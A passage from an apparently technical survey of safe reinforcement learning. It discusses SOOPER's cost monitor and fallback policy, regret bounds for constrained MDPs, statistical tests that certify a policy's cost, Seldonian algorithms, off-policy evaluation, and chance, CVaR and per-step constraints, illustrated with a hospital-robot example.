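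The algorithm falls back on the safe policy only if the uncertainty about that policy's cost exceeds half its slack. Each fallback episode provides data about the safe policy, so the number of such episodes grows only with the logarithm of $K$. In all other episodes, the agent scores actions by combining optimistic reward with pessimistic cost, and takes higher-scoring actions more often. The algorithm finds the single number that balances the two by bisection, which halves the range of candidates at each step and so narrows it by a factor of about a million in 20 steps. The method handles one constraint, on the expected total cost of an episode. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues note that a limit at every step can be too cautious, since a drone may briefly use a lot of power as long as it doesn't empty its battery.

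### SOOPER: a monitor and a fallback

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) extends the principle to robots with continuous states and neural networks. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy, called a *policy prior*, that designers have trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The agent can switch to this fallback policy partway through an episode.

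SOOPER learns a model of the environment and uses it to compute $Q(s,a)$, a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the fallback. At every simulated step it adds a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty, so unfamiliar situations count as expensive. During a real episode, a monitor keeps a running total $C_t$ of the cost so far. The agent may take the learned policy's action at step $t$ only if

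$$C_t + \gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t) < b ,$$

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the budget is 10 and there is no discounting. If the cost so far is 6 and the next action followed by the fallback would cost at most 3, the agent goes ahead. If the cost so far has reached 7 and the estimate is 3.5, the total would be 10.5, so the fallback takes over.

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost of every episode stays within the budget. The agent takes an action only if switching to the fallback policy afterwards would still keep the expected cost within the budget. The rule as written repeats this check at every step, but the proof assumes that once the agent switches, it follows the fallback policy for the rest of the episode. The proof therefore covers only implementations that make the switch permanent within an episode.

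The argument has a gap when harm depends on chance, because the monitor counts the cost so far, not the risk the agent has taken. Suppose the fallback is harmless, the budget is 0.2, and each trip through the hall has a 15 per cent chance of a collision. The check allows the first trip. After each trip without a collision, the cost so far is still zero, so the check allows another. Over three trips, the chance of a collision is $1 - 0.85^3$, or about 39 per cent, nearly twice the budget. The proof bounds the cost at the switch as though the time of the switch were fixed in advance, but here a collision triggers the switch.

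The gap is small when cost builds up in many small amounts, because the running total reflects the risk taken. When accidents are rare and a harmless fallback is available, the monitor could add 0.15 to the total for every trip, whether or not a collision happens, which would rule out the second trip.

### Training in a model that stops early

The learned policy trains in the model, where its mistakes harm nobody. A simulated episode ends as soon as the monitor would switch to the fallback, and the agent receives a low estimate of what the fallback would have earned from there. Suppose a route earns 4 points before the fallback takes over, and the fallback would earn at least 2 more. The route is worth 6 points, so the agent prefers one that earns 7 without triggering the switch. The training problem no longer contains a budget, so the algorithm has no penalty weight on cost to adjust and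 avoids the oscillations of primal-dual methods. The agent also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Data from these states make the cost estimates less pessimistic, so the monitor allows more policies.

Wendl and colleagues bound the reward regret after $K$ episodes by a multiple of $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{K}$. Γ measures how much the agent can learn about the dynamics from the data, and grows slowly if the dynamics are smooth. The bound is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than $K^{1/7}$. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, a calibrated model, and dynamics, rewards and costs that change at a limited, known rate.

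The theorem also assumes that, from every state, the fallback would cost no more than the optimal policy. If it costs more, SOOPER may converge only to the best policy that always leaves enough budget to switch to the fallback. The optimal policy's cost must also be strictly below the budget, and the constant in the bound grows as this gap shrinks. But when reward and cost conflict, the optimal policy normally uses the whole budget, so for the hospital robot the theorem could only compare SOOPER with a policy slightly more cautious than the optimal one.

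### Benchmarks and a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. They trained the fallback under altered physics, such as a pole of a different length, and then let SOOPER learn under the true physics. They estimated rewards and costs from batches of 128 episodes. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks and did at least as well as every competitor that also stayed within it. The competitors all started from the same cautious policy and included a standard primal-dual method and SAILR, an earlier algorithm with a backup policy.

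The fallback also helps the agent learn. In one test, the robot had to reach a goal half as large as the one its fallback had trained on, and agents that learned from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes. With a braking rule in place of the fallback, the agent stayed safe but learned more slowly. In another test, random disturbances of up to 0.25 on control signals between −1 and 1 did not cause violations.

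The hardware experiment used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. Starting from a fallback trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback's reward and satisfied the constraint throughout training, again over five seeds. Wendl and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a fallback trained on 25,000 recorded transitions, roughly ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on the fallback without violating the constraint.

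These results show that the method can work outside the conditions of its theorems. The theorems require the cost to change at a limited rate, but in several tasks it jumps when the robot enters a forbidden area. However, the costs accumulate over many steps, so the tests do not examine the gap for rare accidents. Five runs are also too few to measure a small failure rate. If one training run in ten failed, all five would still succeed 59 per cent of the time.

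### What has to be installed

The safety theorem and the reported costs apply to the learned policy together with its monitor and fallback. But the published algorithm returns only the learned policy, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this policy is feasible on its own.

There is some reason to expect the learned policy to be fairly safe without the fallback. SOOPER used the fallback less as training went on, so the learned policy had become much more cautious. When Wendl and colleagues stopped ending simulated episodes early, costs remained high on two tasks. But because of the early endings, the learned policy never practises what to do after the point where the fallback would take over. Suppose the budget is 10 and the fallback takes over in 2 per cent of episodes. If those episodes would cost 100 each without the fallback, and the others cost 9 each, the average without it is 10.8,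 which is over the budget.

The user should therefore install the whole system, including the cost estimates and the running total. Copying only the neural network that chooses the actions is not enough, because the choice depends on the cost so far as well as on the current state.

Every policy that OptPess-LP and OPSE-LCMDP use is feasible by itself, so the user can install any of them without a monitor. Low reward regret is also more informative, because there are no unsafe episodes to offset poor performance in others. If a manufacturer draws one stored policy at random for each of 1,000 hospitals, every hospital gets a feasible robot. The last policy is feasible too, although it may be more cautious than most.

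### The price of caution

The table compares these methods with algorithms that have weaker guarantees. It omits constants, logarithms and terms that do not grow with $K$. Here $d$ is the number of features.

| Algorithm | Does the agent know a safe policy? | Guarantee on cost during learning | Bound on reward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs of Efroni and colleagues | no | strong cost regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ | $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$ |
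| FlexDOME | no | strong cost regret of order $\log K$ | of order $K^{5/6}$ |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | no, only the cost of one | ordinary cost regret below a constant | $(H^3/\zeta_0)\sqrt{S^3AK}$ |
| OptPess-LP | yes | every policy feasible | $(H^3/\zeta_0)\sqrt{S^3AK}$ |
| OPSE-LCMDP | yes | every policy feasible | $(1/\zeta_0)\sqrt{d^5H^8K}$ |

OptPess-LP has a regret bound $H/\zeta_0$ times as large as that of the linear programs of Efroni and colleagues. With $H = 20$ steps and a slack of $\zeta_0 = 0.5$, it is 40 times as large. Because the bound on average regret falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, guaranteeing the same average regret takes $40^2 = 1{,}600$ times as many episodes. This factor, $H^2/\zeta_0^2$, has the same form as the extra data needed to return a policy with no violation.

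Knowing a safe policy in advance is valuable. FlexDOME starts without one, and with all constants set to 1, its average loss after a million episodes is still 0.1. With a regret of $\sqrt{K}$, it would be 0.001.

Some of the extra regret from staying safe during learning is unavoidable. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* proves that if total violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$, the regret must depend on the Slater gap. But according to Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, nobody knows whether the gap must appear in the factor multiplying $\sqrt{K}$, as it does in all existing safe algorithms. In a known lower bound for single-state problems, the gap appears only in a term that does not grow with $K$. The extra regret might therefore be a one-off loss early in training.

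The bounds are better when the fallback has more slack, but they don't account for the reward it earns. A robot whose fallback is to stay at its charging station has a slack of 0.2, twice that of the corridor, so it could use the hall on one shift in five from the start. It would earn 2 points per shift on average, while the robot that falls back on the corridor would earn 6.4.

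## How can one policy be tested before use, and what should the test measure?

Most of the learners described so far come with a proof about their policies, but a designer may be unable to check the proof's assumptions. The designer can test more directly whether a policy is feasible by stopping training, running the policy for many episodes and measuring its cost. This test works whatever algorithm produced the policy. It can still mislead if the designer has already used the same data to choose the policy, or if the average cost is low despite a few disastrous episodes.

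### Learning well and recommending well

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) studies a learner that tries one of several options in each of $n$ rounds and then recommends one. The *simple regret* is the difference in average reward between the best option and the recommended one. It excludes the losses from choosing worse options during the $n$ rounds, which the usual *cumulative regret* adds up. A company that tests skin creams before choosing one to sell cares about simple regret, but in a trial with severely ill patients, cumulative regret matters because every wrong treatment does harm.

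Low cumulative regret does help with the recommendation. As with the mixture policy, a learner that picks an option at random, in proportion to how often it tried each one, has an expected simple regret equal to its average cumulative regret. But Bubeck and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction. Suppose each try either pays out or doesn't, and a learner's expected cumulative regret is at most a constant times $f(n)$, whatever the payout rates. Then for any three or more options with different payout rates below 1, the options can be ordered so that

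$$\mathbb{E}[\text{simple regret}] \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D f(n)},$$

where Δ is the gap between the two best options and $D$ does not depend on $n$. The ordering matters only because a learner that always recommends the first option would sometimes be right by luck.

A lower guaranteed cumulative regret raises this floor on simple regret. A learner with low cumulative regret soon stops trying options that look bad, and the best option may look bad by chance. If the best option succeeds half the time, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000, but the chance that it fails 1,000 times in a row is negligible. The best possible cumulative regret grows like the logarithm of $n$, which makes the floor shrink only like a power of $n$. If a learner instead divides its tries equally among the options and recommends the one with the best average, its simple regret shrinks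 exponentially.

The theorem matters only for large $n$. In simulations with 20 options, Bubeck and colleagues found that a low-regret learner made better recommendations at moderate values of $n$, because equal division uses most of its tries on poor options. The simulations never reached the values of $n$ where equal division recommends better, since both simple regrets are tiny by then.

With several states the difference can be much larger. *Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) gives an example in which the best first action rarely leads to a certain state, while a worse first action always does. Suppose the best action leads there once in 100 episodes. A low-regret learner nearly always takes that action, so it needs about 100 times as many episodes to learn what to do in the rare state as a learner that takes the worse action to get there. A mistake in a rare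 state hardly affects the expected reward but matters a great deal if it causes a serious accident. *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (2022) proves a similar result for problems described by $d$ features, where low-regret learners can need at least $d$ times as much data.

Wagenmaker and colleagues also point out that relying on a regret bound for a single policy takes many episodes. If we want to be 95 per cent sure that one policy drawn at random from training is close to optimal, the standard argument multiplies the number of episodes needed by $1/0.05^2 = 400$. For the whole mixture, the factor is only $\ln(1/0.05)$, or about 3.

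### Recommending is not certifying

A learner can recommend a good policy without having enough evidence to show that it is good. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) calls simple regret an "unverifiable" measure because the learner does not have to confirm its own performance.

Li and Cheung (2026), in *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback*, require the learner to confirm a policy before returning it. Stated in terms of costs, the learner must find a policy within the budget or report that none exists, and it may be wrong with probability at most δ. Their algorithm explores until some policy looks good enough at a low confidence level. It then runs only that policy, on new episodes, until the evidence is strong. If the lowest achievable cost is $g$ below the budget and an episode has $H$ steps, this confirmation takes on the order of $H^2\ln(1/\delta)/g^2$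 episodes, regardless of the number of states and actions.

Proving that no policy is feasible is much harder, because any neglected action might lead to a policy with lower cost. Li and Cheung show that the number of episodes must then grow with the number of states times the number of actions. If the lowest achievable cost equals the budget exactly, no algorithm with this guarantee finishes in a finite expected time.

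A designer usually wants the feasible option with the highest reward. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) considers the case where separate experiments measure reward and each constraint, as when chemists measure a drug's potency, solubility and toxicity. Telling whether an option meets a limit takes a number of samples proportional to one over the squared distance to that limit. An option that is 0.1 inside one limit and 0.02 inside another needs about 2,600 units of testing, 100 for the first limit and 2,500 for the second. Rejecting an option takes less testing because one broken limit is enough, and a limit broken by 0.2 takes only 25 units to detect.

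Testing every option for feasibility first wastes samples on options that are near a limit but have a poor reward, while looking for the highest reward first wastes samples on comparing options that are plainly unsafe. Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm tests feasibility and reward together and rejects each option on whichever ground is easier to establish. As δ approaches zero, no algorithm needs fewer samples.

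### The size of a fresh test

Suppose a designer has settled on one policy and runs it for $N$ new, independent episodes, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\hat C$ be the average measured cost. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, limits the chance that the measured cost is too low by $m$ or more:

$$\Pr\big(\hat C \le V_c(\pi) - m\big) \le e^{-2Nm^2}.$$

The designer accepts the policy only if $\hat C + m \le b$. An infeasible policy can pass only if its measured cost is at least $m$ too low, so setting the right-hand side to δ limits the chance of this error to δ:

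$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}, \qquad N = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m^2}.$$

For 95 per cent confidence and a margin of 0.05, $N$ is $3.0/0.005$, or about 600 episodes.

A policy whose true cost is 0.05 under the budget passes this test only about half the time, because its measured cost is as likely to be too high as too low. For it to pass 95 per cent of the time, the designer must halve the margin to 0.025, which takes four times as many episodes.

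| True distance below the budget | Episodes for a margin of this size | Episodes to guarantee a 95% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 60,000 |

No finite test can confirm that a policy stays within its cost budget if the policy uses the whole budget. A designer who wants a certificate must therefore train for a cost below the budget, and a smaller margin requires a longer test. If costs range from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 1, the same absolute margin requires 400 times as many episodes.

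Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible spread of costs, so a test tailored to the actual distribution of costs can pass a safe policy more often. Suppose the hospital robot ends its shift at the first collision, so that a shift costs either 0 or 1, and its true collision rate is 0.15 against a budget of 0.2. An exact test based on the binomial distribution accepts the robot if it has at most 103 collisions in 600 shifts. The robot passes this test about 94 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time under Hoeffding's inequality.

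These calculations assume independent episodes. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, jobs start from the state earlier jobs left behind. Treating each job as a separate observation would make the results look more certain than they are, so *HolidayFactory 1.0* recommends using whole runs as the unit or accounting for the dependence. The same applies to a hospital robot's shifts if it leaves a trolley in the corridor at the end of one shift and runs into it on the next.

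The designer must also fix the number of episodes in advance. If she checks after every episode and stops once the policy passes, a policy slightly over the budget has many chances to pass by luck. *Sequential* tests allow repeated checks by using a wider margin, as Li and Cheung's algorithm does. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes a sequential test that compares policies in 10 to 50 trials and saves up to 32 per cent of the trials. Graded scores can save more trials than pass-or-fail scores. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), one sequential method used graded scores to establish in 18 trials a difference that would have taken 80 with pass-or-fail scores.

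Robotics tests are often far smaller than the table requires. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, the field's reference protocol sets no minimum number of trials. A team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 trials on real robots and 200 in simulation for each policy, task and condition, but does not choose these numbers to reach a target accuracy. Even if all 50 real-robot trials succeed, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is nearly 6 per cent.

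### Why the best-looking policy looks too good

Training produces thousands of policies. If we test many of them and keep the one with the lowest measured cost, that measurement will usually be below the policy's true cost, because choosing the minimum favours policies that were lucky in the test as well as policies whose true cost is low.

Suppose 100 policies from the toy problem all act fast with probability 0.55, so each exceeds the budget of 0.5 by 0.05. If the designer tests each policy in 100 episodes, each measured cost has a standard error of 0.05. The lowest of the 100 measurements is typically about 2.5 standard errors below the true cost, at 0.43. The policy with that measurement appears to be well under the budget, but it is as unsafe as the other 99.

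A significance test does not solve this by itself. Suppose each of the 100 policies acts fast with probability 0.51, like the late policies of the agent that approached the budget from outside. With 100 episodes, an exact test at 95 per cent confidence accepts such a policy about 3 per cent of the time. If the designer tests all 100, at least one will pass about 95 per cent of the time.

One remedy is to divide the 5 per cent risk of error among the candidates. With 100 candidates, each gets 0.05 per cent, and a margin of 0.05 then requires $\ln(100/0.05)/0.005$, or about 1,500 episodes per candidate instead of 600, for a total of 150,000. Choosing one candidate with a rough comparison and then testing only that one on new data usually takes fewer episodes. With 100 episodes per candidate for the comparison and 2,400 for the final test, the total is 12,400.

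*Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (Zhang, Fiez and colleagues, 2025) divides website experiments into a search and a validation stage. The algorithm first sends more visitors to the most promising new designs, which makes the search efficient but makes the usual estimates of each design's quality unreliable. It then tests the winner against the current website on every measure, such as revenue and safety. Because the search aims to find the design most likely to pass this test, it considers the variability of the results as well as their average. Similarly, the constrained policy with the highest reward may be a poor choice if it is so close to the cost limit that it will probably fail validation.

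If a policy fails its test and the designer adjusts it until it passes on the same data, those data have helped select the policy. She needs fresh episodes for each attempt and must divide the allowed risk among the attempts. Li and Cheung's algorithm sets the risk allowed in each confirmation round to a fifth of the previous round's, so the total stays below δ however many rounds it takes.

### Learners that may return nothing

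Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build the test into the learner. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour, where a value above zero is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(\text{returned solution}) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

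In their main design, the algorithm splits its data in two. It uses the first part to choose a candidate that should perform well and pass the coming test, and the second part to calculate a confidence limit on $g$ for that candidate. If the limit is above zero, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

Thomas and colleagues applied a version of this method to insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, using a detailed simulator of human metabolism. Their Seldonian algorithm received daily records from an existing dosing policy and looked for a better one that would not increase a measure of low blood sugar. A comparison algorithm used the same kind of data without the safety test. Although its reward penalised low blood sugar, it often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months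 of data.

This is good evidence that the safety test helps, though 200 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 1.5 per cent. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle and do not recommend the policies for clinical use. Their constraint compares the new policy with the old one, so if the old policy was over a medical limit, the new one may be too. The method also cannot prevent harm that the user did not think to include in $g$.

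Some algorithms test a policy with approximations such as Student's *t*-test, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve. These algorithms are called *quasi-Seldonian* because their guarantees depend on assumptions like this one, which are reasonable but false. The *t*-test often needs less data than Hoeffding's inequality, but it can fail when rare episodes have very high costs and none appears in the test data.

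More than 5 per cent of approved policies can also be unsafe under this guarantee. Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidates, of which 900 are just over the budget and 100 are well below it. If the test wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the infeasible policies and correctly accepts 95 per cent of the feasible ones, it approves 45 infeasible policies and 95 feasible ones, so about a third of the approved policies are infeasible. A test therefore cannot make up for a training method that rarely produces feasible candidates.

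### Testing a policy without running it

A fresh test can itself do harm. If the hospital ran a 600-shift test of a robot that always uses the main hall, the robot would have about 300 collisions before the hospital rejected it. Thomas and colleagues avoid this with *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates the cost of a new policy from the records of an old one.

The basic technique, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If the old policy μ recorded $N$ episodes with costs $C_1,\dots,C_N$, the estimate for the new policy π is

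$$\hat V_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i C_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_h \mid s_h)}{\mu(a_h \mid s_h)},$$

where the product runs over the steps of episode $i$. The estimate is right on average, provided that the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take.

The weights multiply over the steps, which can make the estimate much less precise. Suppose each episode has 20 decisions, and the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability. If the new policy takes the first action 60 per cent of the time, the average squared weight is $1.04^{20}$, or about 2.2, so the estimate is only a little less precise than a direct test. If the new policy takes it 90 per cent of the time, the average squared weight is about 20,000, and 10,000 recorded episodes may give a less precise estimate than one direct episode.

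For a policy that always takes the first action, only about one recorded episode in a million matches its actions. With 10,000 records, there is a 99 per cent chance that none does. If none does, every weight is zero, and so is the estimated cost, however dangerous the new policy is. A *t*-test would make this worse, because the measured spread is also zero and the estimate looks perfectly precise. Hoeffding's inequality would avoid the mistake by allowing for weights of up to a million, but the margin would then be too large for the policy to pass.

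In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) recommends checking how well the records cover the new policy's behaviour before considering deployment. If coverage is poor, the designer should report a range for the cost and wait for more data before deploying the policy.

The designer can also collect better data cautiously. In *SaVeR*, Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024) start with a default policy that is known to be safe, then choose other policies that visit the situations contributing most to the uncertainty about the new policy's reward. The learner returns to the default policy whenever its running safety total falls too far below what the default alone would have achieved. This method estimates the new policy's reward more efficiently than running that policy does. However, they also show that in some problems no safe method can collect the data efficiently,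 even one that knows how variable each action's results are. The safety rule also applies to a running total, so careful episodes can offset risky ones during the evaluation.

Records can be used to estimate more than a policy's average cost. UMass' *AI Safety Research* lists later work on Seldonian methods, including a 2021 paper on how to use old data to estimate, with high confidence, the variance of a new policy's results. Variance matters because two policies with the same average cost can carry very different risks.

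### What an average hides

Suppose the budget is an expected cost of 10 per episode. Policy A always costs 9, spread evenly over 20 steps. Policy B costs nothing in 90% of episodes and 90 in the other 10%, all in a single step. Both have an expected cost of 9, so both are feasible and will pass a sufficiently long test of average cost. The table applies four kinds of limit to them.

| What the limit applies to | Policy A | Policy B |
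|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an episode | 9 | 9 |
| Probability that an episode costs more than 20 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 9 | 90 |
| Highest cost of a single step | 0.45 | 90 |

If costs cannot be negative, a budget on expected cost weakly limits how often disasters can occur. If the expected cost is $b$, at most a share $b/d$ of episodes can cost $d$ or more. With a budget of 10, up to one episode in nine could cost 90. Where a single episode can do irreversible damage, the designer needs to choose a different limit before training, because training a policy to meet an expected budget does not teach it to avoid rare disasters.

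### The probability of failure

A *probabilistic constraint*, also called a chance constraint, limits how often the cost of an episode exceeds some amount $d$:

$$\Pr(C > d) \le p .$$

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of limit on policies that a customer buys from another company and cannot inspect. An episode fails if its total cost exceeds the limit or if the policy does not achieve its task. Without the second condition, a policy could look safe by ending every episode early, before much cost had built up. The test uses exact binomial bounds for the failure probability and Hoeffding's inequality for average performance, and the customer repeats it with noise in the sensors and controls.

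When there are no failures, the size of the test is easy to calculate. A policy with a failure rate of $p$ gets through $N$ independent episodes without a failure with probability $(1-p)^N$. To rule out rates above $p$ with 95 per cent confidence, this must be at most 0.05, so

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in at most 1 in 20 episodes, it must complete 59 independent test episodes without a failure. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 episodes without a failure. If the designer decides before testing to allow one failure, the second test needs about 4,700 episodes.

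The policy must be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. In a test of 3,000 episodes that allows no failures, a policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes still has a 26 per cent chance of being rejected. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a policy must fail at most about once in 60,000 episodes.

One hospital robot working three shifts a day would need almost three years to complete 3,000 shifts. A fleet of 100 could complete them in ten days, if all the robots use the same policy and the test hospitals resemble those where the policy will be deployed. Even a confirmed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 shifts may be too high for a large fleet, because 1,000 robots would have an average of one failure per shift. *Physical AI* points out that 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the success rate is at least about 83 per cent, and that claims about rare events need dedicated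 tests.

### The worst tail

A limit on failure probability does not distinguish between an episode that is slightly over $d$ and a catastrophe. A *tail constraint* limits the average cost of the worst episodes. The usual measure is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which for a share α of episodes is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_t \Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-t)\big] \Big\}.$$

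The best $t$ is the cost that separates the worst share α of episodes from the rest, and the second term adds the average amount by which those episodes exceed $t$. For policy B with α = 0.1, CVaR is 90. When α is 1, CVaR is the expected cost. If a policy's CVaR is at most $d$, its cost exceeds $d$ in at most a share α of episodes, so the tail limit is stricter than the corresponding probabilistic limit.

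The formula also gives a way to test a tail limit. For any $t$ fixed in advance, the expression in brackets is at least as large as the CVaR, so an upper confidence limit on that expression also applies to the CVaR. With costs between 0 and 1, the second term can be as large as $(1-t)/\alpha$. If α = 0.1 and $t$ = 0.5, the range is 5 instead of 1, so a margin of 0.05 takes 25 times as many episodes as before, or 15,000. More episodes are needed because only about one in ten provides information about the tail.

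Such limits also affect how a learner chooses among options. Zhang and colleagues list earlier selection methods that constrain risk (2018) or variance (2023). Variance measures danger less directly, since it also rises when some episodes have unusually low costs.

### Every state and every step

A policy can have an acceptable average because it does well in common situations and badly in uncommon ones. Suppose the hospital robot causes 0.1 expected collisions on nine shifts out of ten and 0.9 on the busiest tenth. Its average of 0.18 is within the budget of 0.2, but everyone who visits during a busy shift faces more than four times the permitted risk. A limit for every starting state would reject it:

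$$V_c(\pi; s) \le b \quad\text{for every starting state } s .$$

The designer then needs a separate test for each kind of shift. With ten kinds, splitting the 5 per cent risk of error among them raises the number of episodes needed for a margin of 0.05 from 600 to about 1,060 per kind, or more than 10,000 in total.

The *per-step* constraint described earlier is stricter still, since it must hold at every step of every episode. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, study a learner that faces this kind of constraint without knowing any safe action in advance. They measure violation in the same way as strong cost regret, but step by step. Their algorithm raises its penalty after each violation and never lowers it. It also tries actions that may be unsafe early on, so that it can avoid the unsafe ones in later episodes.

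When costs are linear in known features, the algorithm's total violation grows as the square root of the number of episodes. Wei, Liu and Ying also prove that no algorithm can guarantee slower growth without further knowledge. A learner that starts with no safe action must therefore break a per-step limit many times during training, so it is even more important to test the final policy separately.

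Such a test can record a failure whenever any step goes over the limit. After 3,000 episodes without a failure, the designer can be confident that at most one episode in 1,000 contains a violation, but she cannot conclude that violations never happen. If a dangerous state arises once in 10,000 episodes, the test has a 74 per cent chance of never reaching it.

To show that a policy is safe in every state, the designer needs more than test episodes. The evidence could be a speed limiter that makes a dangerous action impossible or a mathematical proof about the controller. GS and colleagues point out that such proofs usually require access to the policy's internal structure, which the seller may refuse to give. Without that access, a customer can use tests to bound how often the policy fails, but cannot rule out failure in an untested state.

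## Do the guarantees hold for neural networks and in changed environments?

Most of the theorems so far assume that the learner stores separate action probabilities for every state, and that the policy will run in the environment where it trained. A robot that steers by camera meets neither condition. There are too many possible images to store probabilities for each one, so a neural network computes them from the image, and designers usually train the network in a simulator.

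### A network that cannot tell two situations apart

Suppose a robot turns left or right twice in each episode. Every right turn costs 1/2, and the robot earns a reward of 1 only if it turns right both times. The budget for expected cost is 1/2. A robot that remembers its first turn can choose that turn at random and repeat it, which gives an expected reward of 1/2 and an expected cost of 1/2. No feasible policy earns more, because every rewarded episode costs 1.

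Now give the robot a network too small to tell the two turns apart, so that it turns right with the same probability $p$ both times. Its expected cost is $p$ and its expected reward is $p^2$. The best feasible network has $p = 1/2$ and earns 1/4. At a price λ on cost, a network scores

$$p^2 - \lambda\big(p - \tfrac12\big).$$

This curve is convex, so its highest point is always at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. At λ = 1, both ends score 1/2, while the best feasible network scores only 1/4. In the earlier toy problem, the optimal policy tied with the others at the right value of λ, but here no value of λ leads the learner to the best feasible network.

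The *duality gap* is the difference between 1/2, the lowest maximum score that any Lagrange multiplier can give, and 1/4, the best feasible reward. The gap is zero when policies are unrestricted, because the achievable pairs of reward and cost then form a convex set. A mixture that uses $p = 0$ in half the episodes and $p = 1$ in the other half earns 1/2 within the budget, which no single network of this size can do. With a tabular policy, a designer could average the visit frequencies to turn the mixture into one policy, but this network cannot represent that policy. An entropy bonus helps only if its weight τ is above 1/4, because with a smaller weight the highest scores stay near $p = 0$ and $p = 1$.

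### How far over the limit can the network be?

A larger network would close the gap in this example, because it only has to remember one turn. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains a language model to write database queries under constraints, proves more generally that the duality gap depends on how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy, and that the gap disappears if the approximation is exact. But a small gap guarantees only that the Lagrange multiplier gives nearly the right value. Infeasible policies can still tie with feasible ones, as they do in the original toy problem, where the gap is zero.

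Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, bound the violation itself. They study supervised learning, where a model makes one prediction for each input and has to keep certain average losses below a limit. Let ν be the greatest distance between any predictor in an ideal, unrestricted class and the nearest network. Let $M$ limit how fast the losses change with the predictions, and let Λ be the sum of the multipliers. Leaving aside small differences between the multipliers in the two results, the bounds are

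$$\text{duality gap} \le M\nu(1+\Lambda), \qquad \text{violation} \le C\sqrt{M\nu(1+\Lambda)} .$$

The constant $C$ is large when the objective is only slightly curved or when the constraints nearly duplicate one another. With one constraint and every other constant equal to 1, the gap is at most 2ν and the violation is at most 6√ν. For ν = 0.0001, the gap is at most 0.0002, but the bound allows a violation of up to 0.06. Reducing the violation bound tenfold requires a network that is 100 times closer to the ideal class.

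In the proof, the violation arises because the network may be unable to represent the best predictor at a given Lagrange multiplier, and because the optimal multiplier for networks may differ from the one for the ideal class. The theorem covers every network that is best at the optimal multiplier for networks, so the user can keep one network instead of a mixture. This works because the objective is strongly convex in the predictions, so the ideal problem has a single best predictor at each multiplier. The theorem does not carry over to ordinary reinforcement learning, where expected reward is linear in visit frequencies and several policies can be equally good at the same multiplier.

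Elenter and colleagues tested their result on records of criminal defendants. A small network had to predict reoffending while keeping its predictions almost the same when the recorded gender or race changed. After accuracy settled, all but one of the constraints were each violated in 30 to 45 per cent of iterations, and at least one constraint was violated in 85 per cent of the iterations shown. Yet the last network was about as accurate and fair as one drawn at random from the stored networks. Giving the network more capacity reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten. So a large network may stay close to its limits throughout training and still slightly exceed at least one of them nearly all the time.

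### Approximation error in the convergence theorems

Entropy damping supplies the curvature that expected reward lacks. Some recent convergence theorems for CMDPs cover policies restricted to a limited class. Lu and colleagues extend their primal-dual method to *log-linear* policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of fixed features and turn the scores into probabilities. For the method to return a policy with errors of order ε, the largest error in approximating an action's long-run value with these features must be of order ε⁴.

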